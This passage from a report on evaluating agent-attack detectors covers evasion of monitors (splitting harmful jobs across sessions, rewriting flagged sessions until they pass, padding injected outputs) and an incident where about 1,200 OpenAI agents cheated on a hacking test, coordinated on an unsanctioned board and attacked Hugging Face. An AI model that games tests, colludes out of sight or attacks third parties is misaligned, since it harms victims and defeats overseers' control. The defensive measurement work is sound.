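5. Report each source separately. Give the number of items, the number of distinct attacks, and whether the classifier could have trained on the source. Averages depend on which datasets a team happened to include. Across the six attack-only datasets in Fomin's study, average recall with the dataset held out was about 73%, but it ranged from 43% on HarmBench to 99% on InjecAgent. The InjecAgent figure was just as unstable in another respect, since the same method caught none of those attacks when Fomin replaced Llama with Qwen-3.5-2B.

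## Attacks on agents and attacks spread over many agents

Most public attack sets consist of single prompts or documents. An AI agent gives attackers more opportunities because it reads emails, files and web pages and then acts through tools such as a payment service. A hijacked agent has to use those tools to do harm, so many detectors look for attacks in the agent trace, which is the record of its tool calls and their results in one session. Even a full trace can be insufficient, because some attacks are spread over several agents and no single trace contains the whole attack.

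### Detecting one hijacked agent

*What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026) audited eleven evaluations of detectors that read agent traces. Attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test items. None of the evaluations varied that share, six did not test on data from a second benchmark or source, and only one used attackers who adapt to the detector.

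The researchers then ran the missing tests on two benchmarks. AgentDrift contains 12,536 synthetic traces from five domains, such as email and banking, that have no tools in common. The AgentDojo data are recorded runs of five commercial models, 2,294 in which an injection succeeded and 392 without an attack. The researchers trained five detectors on AgentDrift and set each detector's threshold to flag 80% of the attacked training traces. They also tested AlignmentCheck, a prompt from Meta that has a language model judge whether an agent's latest action serves a goal the user did not set. It had not been trained on either benchmark. The figures in the table are AUROCs.

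| Detector | What it reads | AgentDrift | AgentDrift, unfamiliar domain and tools | AgentDojo, after training on AgentDrift | AgentDojo, after training there |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour regression | Counts and lengths, no tool names | 0.830 | 0.792–0.896 | 0.482 | 0.741 |
| Combined regression | The same, plus which tools the agent used | 0.879 | 0.739–0.862 | 0.473 | 0.797 |
| Sequence network | The same, plus the order of the tools | 0.936 | 0.639–0.736 | 0.513 | 0.840 |
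| Step embeddings | The meaning of each step's text | 0.998 | 0.904–0.959 | 0.481 | 0.956 |
| Word frequencies | All the text in the trace | 0.999 | 0.980–0.996 | 0.520 | 0.996 |
| AlignmentCheck on Llama 3.3 | The user's request and the agent's actions | 0.856 | 0.829–0.925 | 0.930 (untrained) | |

Despite its respectable AUROC, the combined regression would produce mostly false alerts if attacks were rare. At its threshold, it caught 77.1% of attacked traces and flagged 19.2% of harmless ones. If 2% of sessions contain an attack, these rates give a precision of 0.076, or about twelve false alerts for every correct one.

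The precision of 0.076 also depends on the mix of harmless traces in the test pool. The detector flagged 11.8% of the ordinary ones and 38.7% of the hard negatives. Precision would be 0.117 if all the harmless traces were ordinary and 0.039 if all were hard negatives. In the actual pool, 27% of the harmless traces were hard negatives, a share that reflects how AgentDrift was built.

Tool names helped only when the tools were familiar. On AgentDrift's ordinary test set, the sequence network did better than the combined regression, which did better than the behaviour regression. When Abbasi and colleagues held out a domain and all its tools, the order reversed in each of the five domains. They also hid a growing share of tool names in the ordinary test set, and the rankings switched when roughly half the tools were unfamiliar.

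Most of this reversal occurred because the sequence network represents every tool missing from its training data with the same "unknown" code. That code was also missing from the data, so training never adjusted the network's response to it. With all tool names hidden, the network's false-positive rate rose from 4.5% to 73.7%. When the researchers replaced about a fifth of the tool names with the unknown code during training, the rate stayed between 5.3% and 7.0%. A team whose customers can connect their own tools should therefore include a test set in which many of the tools are new.

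Some detectors also relied on tool output length, a cue that attackers control. In AgentDrift, attacked traces tend to have short tool outputs. Adding 1,200 characters to each injected output cut the combined regression's recall from 77.1% to 3.3% and the sequence network's from 68.2% to zero. The experiment measured only the detectors' scores, so it does not show whether the longer injections would still have fooled an agent.

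### Why the untrained monitor transferred

None of the detectors trained on AgentDrift ranked AgentDojo's traces better than chance. The same designs reached AUROCs between 0.741 and 0.996 when the researchers trained them on AgentDojo, so its difficulty does not explain the failure. The detectors had apparently learned how each dataset's text was produced. The token "2026" appeared in 74% of AgentDrift's harmless training traces and in fewer than 5% of the attacked ones. In AgentDojo, five fixed attack phrases appeared in 99.6% of the successful attacks and in no harmless trace, so a rule that searched for them had an AUROC of 0.998.

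Leave-one-dataset-out testing revealed a less severe form of this problem in prompt classifiers. Abbasi and colleagues tested transfer in one direction between one pair of benchmarks that differ in their tools, tasks, attacks and labels, so the result cannot show which difference is responsible. The labels have some effect, because counting AgentDojo's 4,987 unsuccessful attacks as harmless raised the combined regression's AUROC from 0.473 to 0.626.

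AlignmentCheck was not trained on AgentDrift, so it could not have learned that benchmark's templates. Its input also excludes tool outputs, which contain the attack phrases. It compares each action with the user's request, and on either benchmark a payment to a stranger is suspicious when the request was "summarise my emails". This is a plausible reason for its success, but the study's design cannot confirm it. Meta had also evaluated the prompt on AgentDojo and may have refined it with those tasks in mind.

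AlignmentCheck ranked traces well but still flagged many harmless ones. It flags a whole trace if it flags any step, so each extra harmless step adds another chance of a false alert. Running on Llama 3.3, it flagged 90.0% of the successful attacks and 17.3% of the harmless traces in AgentDojo. At those rates, if 20 of 1,000 sessions contained attacks, it would raise 18 correct flags and about 170 false ones, a precision of 0.096. For half the flags to be correct at the same recall, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1.8%.

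A stronger model helped on only one benchmark. With Claude Sonnet 5.5, the monitor flagged 3.8% of AgentDojo's harmless traces, for a precision of 0.320 at the same attack rate (95% interval 0.203 to 0.591). On AgentDrift, it flagged 31.3% of the harmless traces, and its precision was 0.054. A team that tested only on AgentDojo would expect about one in three flags to be correct, but on traffic like AgentDrift's, only about one in nineteen would be.

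### Attacks that no single trace contains

A multi-agent attack is one whose harm depends on what several agents do, or on what one agent does in several separate sessions. The table lists three kinds, which differ in the records an evaluator has to examine together.

| Kind of attack | What happens | Unit of analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Split job | Someone divides a harmful job into innocent-looking pieces, gives them to separate agents or sessions, and combines the results | The account, or all the accounts one person controls |
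| Relayed injection | An instruction planted in something one agent reads reaches another agent through a report, message or shared file | The whole delegated task, including every agent's trace and every handoff |
| Coordination | Agents exchange information or divide work in pursuit of a goal that no user gave them | The group of agents and the channels they share |

A split job may look harmless in every trace, because a person assembles the pieces outside the system. In a relayed injection, the agent that does the damage may never have read the poisoned page. Coordinating agents may each send messages that look like ordinary teamwork. One incident can combine these attacks, for example if an injected agent recruits others.

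Besides choosing the unit, the evaluator needs a way to link the records. An account number links the parts of a split job only if the attacker uses one account for all of them. Logs of delegated tasks have to record what each agent passed to which other agent, because a log of one agent's commands will not show who else read the file it wrote.

### Ten pieces and one shared feature

Suppose a user splits a job into ten pieces, and a classifier flags each piece with probability 0.2. The company investigates if at least one piece is flagged. If the misses are independent, the classifier misses all ten pieces with probability 0.8^10, about 0.11, so it catches the job about 89% of the time.

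Now suppose the user gives the same cover story in every session, and the classifier's response to that story decides all ten results. It flags every piece in a fifth of such jobs and none in the rest. Its recall on single pieces is still 20%, but its recall on jobs is also 20%. Other patterns give other answers:

| How the flags fall | Pieces flagged | Jobs with at least one flag |
|---|---|---|
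| Exactly two pieces in every job | 20% | 100% |
| Independently | 20% | 89% |
| Never in half the jobs; independently at 40% per piece in the others | 20% | 50% |
| All ten pieces or none | 20% | 20% |

A test on single pieces measures the 20% in the middle column but doesn't show which row applies. To find out, a team has to keep the pieces of each job together in its test set and count the jobs with at least one flag.

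Harmless users accumulate false flags as they send more requests. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless requests and its errors are independent, a user who sends 400 harmless requests has a 98% chance of being flagged at least once, so a team that investigated every flagged account would investigate nearly all heavy users. A detector for attacks split across many requests therefore has to assess the requests together, and the team has to test it on complete histories from harmless users as well as on complete attacks.

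### Simulations of split jobs

In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) measured how much it helps an attacker to split up a question. They generated 4,800 candidate questions and kept those that safety-trained models refuse and weak models get wrong, which left 50 in biology and some in cybersecurity. In their simulation, a weak model breaks a question into pieces, sends them to a stronger model and combines the answers. With GPT-5 as the stronger model, the attacker correctly answered 1.3% of the biology questions by asking directly and 45.3% by splitting them.

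The pieces were hard to recognise one at a time. Llama Guard 3, a classifier from Meta, separated pieces of forbidden questions from pieces of permitted ones with an AUROC of 0.60, which rose to 0.76 after training on pieces made in the same way. Brown and colleagues then built a detector that keeps each user's 30 most suspicious prompts, out of as many as 400, and has a model judge them together. This raised the trained Llama Guard's AUROC only from 0.76 to 0.79, but raised the larger Llama-3-70B's from 0.71 to 0.86. Attackers could still cause many more false positives by mixing in harmless prompts. The simulated users' prompts were drawn at random, so they may lack the shared features, such as a repeated cover story, that would make a real person's pieces pass or fail together.

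Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, compared three ways of delivering the pieces of a harmful job. They tested nine models on two jobs, one of them a phishing attack, in 1,080 runs. A run counted as successful if it produced at least half the items on a checklist. The success rate was 18.7% when a single prompt contained all the pieces, 26% when the pieces arrived over several turns of one conversation, and 37.4% when a new agent handled each piece. Splitting made no meaningful difference for two of the models.

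They then tested three detectors on 336 simulated scenarios. One judged each session alone and had a recall of 44.6%. Another judged the 20 most suspicious messages from all of a user's sessions and had a recall of 72.0%. Their own detector, Magnet, compares each session's output with an expert-written list of the components that known attacks require. It records the matches in an inventory for each user and flags the user once the inventory covers enough of an attack. Its recall was 75.0%. Most of the improvement therefore came from looking across sessions, and Magnet's inventory added only three percentage points.

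The inventory may help more against an attacker who floods the history with copies of one session. With 25 copies, Magnet's recall was 66%, compared with 43% for the message-selecting detector, but with 15 copies Magnet's recall was lower, at 62% compared with 71%. Isak and Dressman assume the attacker uses one account and does not adapt. Magnet also cannot detect an attack whose components are not on its list, so the 75.0% applies only to attacks the defenders had already thought through.

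Defenders can review the combined result of some split jobs, but not when the attacker takes the pieces away. Isak and Dressman describe another benchmark, MOSAIC-Bench, in which a series of harmless-looking work tickets leads coding agents to build a security hole into shared software, where a defender can review the combined code. The hole appeared in 53% to 86% of attempts, and reviewing models approved about a quarter of the vulnerable changes.

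### What happens when an attacker rewrites the pieces

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) introduces a test with 26 attacks and 28 harmless scenarios, half of which resemble attacks. Each scenario covers many sessions and comes with a policy that states what the agent may do. Three detectors used the same Claude model. In the first, the model read each session alone. In the second, it read the full log of all sessions, and in the third, it read only the 50 most suspicious fragments from the log.

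The detector that read sessions one at a time flagged 113 of the 629 sessions in the original attack scenarios, or 18%. It still caught all 26 attacks, because each contained at least one flagged session. This is close to the independent case in the example above, where the detector catches most jobs despite a low detection rate per piece.

A second model then rewrote the flagged sessions. It received the detector's criticisms and had up to six attempts at each session, but it had to preserve details that connect one session to another, such as file names and web addresses. It got 90 of the 113 sessions past the detector.

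| What the detector read | Attacks caught, original | Attacks caught, rewritten | Ordinary harmless scenarios flagged | Harmless scenarios resembling attacks flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each session alone | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
| The full log | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| The 50 most suspicious fragments | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The fall from 26 to 14 is weak evidence of how well such detectors work in general, because the rewriting continued until that detector let the session through or the attempts ran out. The other two results are more informative, since the rewriting did not target those detectors. The full log contained all the links between sessions and fitted easily into the model's context window, yet the detector that read it missed half the rewritten attacks. So giving a model more of the history is evidently not enough.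 The exact ranking of the detectors is less certain, because the test used only 26 attacks and one family of models.

The fragment detector missed only one of the original attacks, in which agents colluded without saying so. Azarafrooz explains that the evidence lies in the relations between agents, so no selection of user messages can recover it. A selection of messages was the right unit to examine for most split jobs, but not for coordination.

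### Whether the flag comes in time

Most tests credit a detector for flagging a harmful job even if the flag comes after the harm is done. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) also scores timing. A flag counts as timely only if it falls between the agent's first commitment to something harmful and the execution of the overall goal. The benchmark's roughly 6,200 simulated traces include 582 harmful jobs, each split into three to thirteen requests. All the requests in a job occur in one conversation, so the monitor does not have to link sessions.

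Monitors that judge the agent's actions had AUROCs of 0.90 to 0.95 on these jobs, but their first flag was timely in only 33% to 50% of them, at a false-positive rate of at most 10%. Nearly all the mistimed flags came early, often on preparatory steps that did no harm themselves. An early flag may be acceptable to a company that only wants a person to review the case, but a company that suspends accounts would be acting before the agent had done anything harmful. Pramod and colleagues also made copies of the harmful conversations, changed so that the agent refuses at the moment the harm would have begun. With most models, the monitors still flagged 28% to 48% of these copies.

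The same benchmark also includes injections, so it can be used to test whether a detector for one kind of attack works on another. A monitor that judged whether the requests were harmful when taken together had an AUROC of 0.96 on split jobs but 0.52 on injections. When the researchers asked it to judge the agent's current action instead, it scored 0.95 on split jobs and 0.99 on injections. Averaging over both kinds of attack would have obscured the first monitor's failure on injections. One model wrote all the conversations and simulated the tools, and the researchers say that good results are not evidence of robustness to a deliberate adversary.

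### Checks at the handoff between agents

Claude Code's auto mode includes checks for injections that pass between agents. When the main agent delegates a task, the classifier examines the request and can refuse it. Anthropic checks at this point because the second agent receives the main agent's instruction as though a user had written it, so an unauthorised task would look authorised from then on. When the second agent returns its results, another check reviews its history. This check can only attach a warning to the results, which the main agent still receives.

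Anthropic's published table of auto mode's error rates has no separate figure for the handoff checks, so it doesn't show how often the classifier refuses a bad delegation or detects a hijacked agent when it returns. These rates can't be worked out from the other figures, because a handoff check examines a whole task or history rather than one action.

A team could test the checks by planting an injection in a page that only the second agent reads. It would then record whether the injection took over that agent, whether the return check flagged it, whether the main agent followed the injected instruction anyway, and whether the action classifier blocked the resulting action. The third result matters because the main agent might ignore a warning from the return check. The return check might also miss an injection that changes only the wording of the second agent's report, since there might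 be no suspicious action to find.

The four results should come from the same runs, because multiplying error rates from separate tests assumes that the checks' misses are independent. Suppose three successive checks each miss 20% of relayed injections. If the misses are independent, 0.8% of the injections get past all three, but if every check misses the same well-disguised injections, 20% do.

### Two incidents

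In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed a cyber-espionage campaign that used an AI agent. According to Azarafrooz, the agent carried out roughly 80% to 90% of a multi-stage intrusion after the attackers convinced it, over many sessions and sub-agents, that it was doing authorised security testing. Each step looked harmless on its own. A shared feature like this false authorisation makes misses dependent, because a classifier that passes one session because of the story will probably pass the next. Testing with an unrelated excuse for each piece of the attack would therefore overestimate the chance of catching such a campaign.

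In the second incident, in July 2026, OpenAI agents worked together to attack the model-sharing site Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes a hack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unsanctioned shared message board. For the investigation, two staff from METR, which evaluates AI models, worked at OpenAI for six days with Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the board between July 7 and July 13. They were taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, found a way to cheat on it within four hours, and then worked together for days to get the scoring system to accept their cheats. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face directly, according to the Washington Examiner's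 *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

The agents communicated even though they ran in separate sandboxes. An evaluator who read one agent's trace would have seen only that agent's part in the exchange. To see the coordination, someone had to combine the traces with the more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents shared.

These agents were running in their developer's own tests, so large internal runs can produce some evidence about coordination before a product has any users. But the evidence is useful only if someone examines it, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was unaware of the attack while it was happening. To learn from such runs, a developer has to record the channels between agents, link the traces and have people read them while the agents are working.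 It also has to contain the agents better than OpenAI did, since the victim was a real company.

One incident is not enough to estimate how often groups of agents coordinate. The 1,200 agents influenced one another, so for this purpose they are closer to one observation than to 1,200. A developer would need to test many separate groups, and the resulting estimate would apply to the models and tasks in those runs. According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that the company did not intend to release. A released model might coordinate less, or in ways that are harder to notice.

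### Claims a simulation can support

A simulation can settle claims about its own scenarios, such as whether a detector catches a particular scripted attack, at what point, and how often over repeated runs. It also allows a fair comparison of two detectors on the same scripts, provided the comparison includes false positives. The table applies this to claims a developer might want to make.

| Claim | Does a simulation support it? |
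|---|---|
| The detector flags this scripted job before the last piece | Yes |
| Judging a user's sessions together catches more of these scripted jobs than judging them separately | Yes, if both methods flag similar numbers of harmless users |
| The detector catches this job when the attacker uses five accounts | Only if the simulation spreads the job over five accounts and hides the link between them |
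| The return check notices a hijacked second agent | Yes, for the injections and tasks in the test |
| The detector catches 75% of split jobs | No |
| Our agents will not coordinate against us | No |

The 75% claim fails because nobody has a list of real split jobs from which to draw a random sample. Whoever writes a simulation decides how many pieces each job has, how suspicious the pieces look, what they share and how much harmless traffic surrounds them. Each choice changes the detection rate, and adding more scripts by the same people does not remove that effect. Azarafrooz therefore rules out using the benchmark's scores to claim absolute rates on production traffic. A developer can still report "caught 19 of 26 scripted attacks", as long as it describes the scripts and says who wrote them and whether the attacker could respond to the detector.

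## Putting bounds on the results

A classifier's measured error rate can differ from its error rate in use because the sample was small, some labels were wrong, or real traffic contains items unlike any in the test. An evaluator can bound each of these errors, but some of the bounds are much wider than others.

In the evaluation of Claude Code's auto mode that Anthropic published in March 2026, the action classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls, missed 17% of 52 overeager actions and missed 5.7% of 1,000 synthetic attempts to exfiltrate data. Anthropic gave no error counts or confidence intervals, but the percentages correspond to about 40 false positives, 9 missed overeager actions and 57 missed exfiltration attempts.

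### How Anthropic gathered the test items

The 10,000 tool calls came from Claude Code sessions run by Anthropic's own employees. Ji and colleagues call this production traffic, but none of it came from customers. Anthropic doesn't report how many employees or sessions produced the calls, or how many of the calls the classifier examined. Claude Code allows file reads and edits inside the project without consulting the classifier. If half of the 10,000 calls were such reads and edits, all 40 blocks fell among the other 5,000, and the false-positive rate on the calls the classifier examined was 0.8%.

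The 52 overeager actions came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards. The set is small because it includes an action only if Claude attempted something dangerous in a real session and somebody noticed. It leaves out every dangerous action that an employee approved and nobody questioned later. Users accept 93% of permission prompts, so there may be many of these, and they may also be harder for a classifier to catch.

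During development, Anthropic also tuned the classifier's first stage for high recall on the 52 actions and compared designs on them when deciding what the classifier should read. Both uses could make the 17% miss rate lower than it would be on new actions.

Anthropic generated the 1,000 theft attempts, which include web requests carrying sensitive data, code pushed to untrusted servers and credentials embedded in web addresses. Many are disguised. If the attempts are variations on a few dozen patterns, they test the classifier on only a few dozen distinct problems.

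The first stage's published miss rate, 6.6% of the 52 actions, doesn't match any whole number of misses, since three would be 5.8% and four would be 7.7%. Anthropic didn't publish the counts. It may have averaged several runs, in which case the full system's nine misses are also approximate.

### Sampling error

A confidence interval shows how far chance in the choice of items could have moved a measured rate. The classifier missed nine of the 52 overeager actions, which gives a 95% exact (Clopper-Pearson) interval of 8.2% to 30.3% for the true miss rate. If the true rate were 8.2%, a sample of 52 would contain nine or more misses only 2.5% of the time, and if it were 30.3%, a sample would contain nine or fewer only 2.5% of the time.

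The Wilson interval is an approximation that needs no search. It keeps every rate *p* within 1.96 standard errors of the observed rate, calculating the standard error from *p* itself. For an observed rate *r* on *n* items, with *z* = 1.96, the ends are

[*r* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* √(*r*(1 − *r*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Many papers use a simpler normal interval, the observed rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error calculated from the observed rate. The table gives all three intervals at the 95% level.

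| Result | Observed rate | Exact | Wilson | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 misses in 52 overeager actions | 17.3% | 8.2% to 30.3% | 9.4% to 29.7% | 7.0% to 27.6% |
| 57 misses in 1,000 theft attempts | 5.7% | 4.3% to 7.3% | 4.4% to 7.3% | 4.3% to 7.1% |
| 40 false positives in 10,000 calls | 0.40% | 0.29% to 0.54% | 0.29% to 0.54% | 0.28% to 0.52% |

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends the normal interval for language-model evaluations in general, but Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that it fails on test sets with fewer than a few hundred items. In their simulations with 100 questions, 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. They prefer a Wilson or simple Bayesian interval to the exact interval, which is usually wider than necessary.

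The normal interval is unreliable for rare errors, even with a large test set, because its accuracy depends on the number of errors as well as the number of items. With 2 false positives in 1,000 harmless items, the normal interval would start below zero, while the exact interval would run from 0.02% to 0.72%. A team that wants a cautious bound can use the exact interval and accept the extra width. SciPy, a free Python library, calculates both the exact and Wilson intervals.

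The 95% means that if a team repeated the whole test many times with new random items, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. If the team tested four times as many overeager actions and the miss rate stayed the same, the interval would be roughly half as wide, running from 13% to 23%.

None of this accounts for a change in the kind of item being classified. Ji and colleagues give an interval for the miss rate on their ambiguous tasks that starts at 73.8%, while the interval for Anthropic's 52 actions ends at 30.3%, so chance can't explain the difference.

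### Carrying the intervals into precision

The classifier caught 43 of 52 overeager actions and had a false-positive rate of 0.4%, so its recall is about 207 times its false-positive rate. From this ratio, the odds formula gives the precision at any assumed prevalence. To account for sampling error, the lowest plausible recall (69.7%) can be combined with the highest plausible false-positive rate (0.54%) for a low estimate of precision, and the highest recall (91.8%) with the lowest false-positive rate (0.29%) for a high estimate.

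| Harmful actions | Precision from the measured rates | Precision from the interval ends |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 68% | 56% to 76% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 17% | 11% to 24% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 2.0% | 1.3% to 3.1% |

Sampling error in the false-positive rate matters more here than sampling error in recall, even though recall was measured on only 52 actions. If 1 action in 1,000 is harmful, varying only the false-positive rate across its interval puts precision between 13% and 22%, while varying only recall puts it between 15% and 19%. The 10,000 calls produced just 40 false positives, so the false-positive rate could easily be a third higher, while recall could be about a sixth lower.

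The precision ranges in the last column have at least about 90% confidence, not 95%. Each of the two intervals has a 95% chance of containing its true rate, and because the samples are separate, the chance that both do is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. When both do, the precision range contains the true precision. It can also contain the true precision when one interval misses its rate, so 90% is a minimum. A team that wants at least 95% confidence can start from two 97.5% intervals.

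The more intervals a report contains, the more likely it is that at least one misses the true value. With twenty independent 95% intervals, one will miss on average. *evalci* (2026), which describes a Python library for comparing models, takes the strict approach of correcting for every pairwise comparison, including those a team might prefer not to report.

Prevalence is the larger unknown in the table. Precision falls from 68% to 2% when prevalence drops from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000, and a bigger test set would not help anyone choose the right row.

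### When a test finds no failures

If a test finds no failures at all, the normal interval has zero width, as though the system were perfect. A better bound follows from asking how high the failure rate could be before a perfect score became surprising. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that *n* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives the largest rate that is still plausible:

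(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the bound is approximately 3/*n*, which is called the rule of three. The rule puts the whole 5% error probability on one side. A program that calculates a two-sided 95% interval puts only 2.5% on that side, which gives a bound of about 3.7/*n*.

Trajectory Labs recorded no successful prompt injections in 720 attempts against Claude Code with auto mode on. The rule of three gives a 95% upper bound on the success rate of 3/720, or about 0.4%. But the 720 attempts were 72 scenarios run ten times each. If runs of the same scenario nearly always have the same result, the ten runs provide little more information than one, and the bound is 3/72, or about 4%.

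The truth probably lies between these figures, but 720 identical results can't show where. The runs against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in its Codex agent could provide a clue. Anthropic reports that 5.83% of them succeeded, which is 42 of 720. If attempts were independent, we would expect those successes to be spread over about 33 scenarios. If they came from only five or six, runs of the same scenario nearly always have the same outcome, at least for that system. Anthropic breaks the results down by type of task but not by scenario.

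The 720 seems to be the number of attempts against each model. If so, three Claude models faced 2,160 attempts in total, but these still covered only 72 scenarios, so pooling the models doesn't justify a bound of 3/2,160. The 0.09% success rate without auto mode would be two successes in 2,160 attempts. Even if auto mode had no effect, there would be about a one in four chance that both successes would occur in the runs without it.

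A bound on new scenarios also requires the tested scenarios to be a random sample of some population. Because Trajectory Labs tuned its attacks to an older model, the bound covers at most further attacks made in the same way. The evidence for any single scenario is weak, because ten failed attacks in a row are consistent with an attack success rate of up to 26%.

### Repeated and related items

Grouping affects every interval, even when a test finds many failures. The calls in one coding session concern the same project, and a classifier that wrongly blocks one command may block the agent's next attempt for the same reason. Forty false positives from 40 sessions are therefore stronger evidence about the false positive rate than 40 from three sessions.

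Miller recommends clustered standard errors for such data. For each pair of items in the same group, the method multiplies their deviations from the average score and adds the product to the usual variance. If items in a group tend to fail together, the products are mostly positive and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. The ratio was 1.88 on a test that translates each question into several languages, and only 1.10 on a third test.

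If Anthropic's employee calls were as strongly grouped as DROP's questions, the normal interval for the 0.4% would widen from 0.28%–0.52% to 0.02%–0.78%. Nobody outside Anthropic can calculate the actual interval, because that requires knowing which calls came from the same session or employee.

Recent security evaluations have begun to account for groups. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) studied security rules that developers write into CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions for Claude Code, and estimated what share the tool's built-in controls could enforce. For the 290 rules about authorisation and approval, the estimate was 6.9%. The published interval, which treats each code repository as a group, is 2.6% to 12.8%, and ignoring the groups would narrow it to 4.5% to 10.4%. *Same Operation, Different Permission* (2026) tests safety classifiers on 160 inputs built from 40 scenarios, each with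 four versions of what the user had authorised, and warns that the inputs are not independent scenarios.

Writing new scenarios reduces uncertainty more than running the same ones more often. In one of Miller's examples, where question difficulty is evenly spread, going from ten runs per question to 100 reduces the variance of the average score by only 15%, while using ten times as many questions would reduce it by 90%. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered standard errors are also unreliable when a test is small.

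### Wrong labels

As with public chat logs, a team that counts all real traffic as harmless will overestimate the false-positive rate, because it records correct blocks as mistakes.

If 1 in 1,000 of the employees' calls were harmful, the 10,000 would include ten. At a recall of 83%, the classifier would block about eight of them. Only about 32 of the 40 blocks would then be mistakes, out of 9,990 harmless calls, and the false-positive rate would be 0.32% instead of 0.4%. In general,

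true false-positive rate = (observed flag rate − prevalence × recall) / (1 − prevalence)

The correction raises the estimated precision at that prevalence from 17% to 21%. It also limits how many of the employees' calls could have been harmful. If the harmful calls resembled the 52 overeager actions, a prevalence above about 0.5% would have produced more than 40 correct blocks.

Reading the 40 blocked calls would remove most of this uncertainty in an hour or two. The labels on the overeager actions are harder to check. Anthropic examined misses and found that in most, the classifier had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to the action. People could also disagree about whether the user had agreed in some of these cases. If users had authorised three of the nine missed actions, the miss rate would be 6 in 49, or 12%.

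### Errors by AI graders

When there are too many items to read, many teams ask a language model to label them, but the quality of those labels is uncertain. In the study of CLAUDE.md files, an AI grader labelled 16.6% of the security rules as enforceable by the built-in controls. Two people labelled a sample of 180 items without seeing the grader's answers or each other's. Only 35% of the rules that the grader had matched to a control had one. The grader counted a match when it found a command, path or domain that a control could block, even if the control couldn't express the whole rule. Multiplying 16.6% by 0.35 gives a rough corrected figure of about 6%, which doesn't account for the grader's mistakes about which instructions concerned security.

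A standard correction, the Rogan-Gladen estimator, comes from medical testing. Suppose a team wants to know what share of a classifier's flags are correct, and has a grader examine them. The share that the grader marks as harmful has two parts:

marked share = true share × grader's recall + (1 − true share) × grader's false-positive rate

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (marked share − grader's false-positive rate) / (grader's recall − grader's false-positive rate)

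*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the formula this way, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that it requires a grader that does better than random guessing.

If the true precision is 17%, a grader with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 20% will mark about 32% of the flags as harmful. If the team used the grader's labels without correcting for its errors, it would report nearly double the true precision. The formula recovers the true value, since (0.32 − 0.20) / (0.90 − 0.20) is about 0.17.

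The grader's error rates are themselves estimates from items that people have labelled. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Its main part is the variance

[*m*(1 − *m*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*n*₀ + *t*² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*n*₁] / (*c* + *s* − 1)²

where *m* is the marked share among *n* graded items, *t* the corrected share, *c* the grader's recall, *s* one minus its false-positive rate, and *n*₀ and *n*₁ the numbers of harmless and harmful items that people labelled to check the grader. With 2,000 graded flags and 100 items of each kind, the interval around 17% runs from about 7% to 27%. Most of its width comes from the harmless items, so 150 harmless and 50 harmful ones would narrow it to about 9% to 25%.

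The team might get a more precise estimate without the grader. If people labelled 200 randomly chosen flags and ignored the other 1,800, the interval would run from about 12% to 22%. Lee and colleagues examined seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers. With the same number of human labels, none of the graders gave a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. On an easier benchmark, a grader based on GPT-4.1-mini did give a more precise estimate.

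The correction also assumes that the grader has the same error rates on the new items as on the ones used to check it. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail when a team compares two systems. The correction divides by *J*, the grader's recall minus its false-positive rate, so a weak grader magnifies any mismatch in error rates. On biology questions, one grader's *J* was 0.18 for answers from one model and 0.53 for answers from another. In one such comparison, where both models shared a single set of checks, the corrected result favoured the wrong model with high confidence.

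When a classifier team releases a new version, it might mistakenly reuse the grader error rates it measured on the old version's flags, even though the new version's flags may be subtler. It should instead have people label a random sample of each version's flags.

With such a sample, the team can instead correct the share of all flags that the grader marked by adding the average difference between the human and grader labels in the sample (human minus grader). Fiedler found that a refinement of this method stayed more stable than Rogan-Gladen when graders were weak. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it still works if the proportion of harmful items in the human-labelled set differs from that in the flags. The first method therefore suits a team whose human labels come from a random sample of the flags, while Rogan-Gladen suits one using an older labelled set with different proportions.

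### Traffic of a kind nobody tested

Suppose that a share *e* of the harmless actions in production are of a kind missing from the test, and the rest resemble the test items. The classifier flags the familiar actions at the measured rate *f*. It flags the unfamiliar ones at an unknown rate *u*. The overall false-positive rate is

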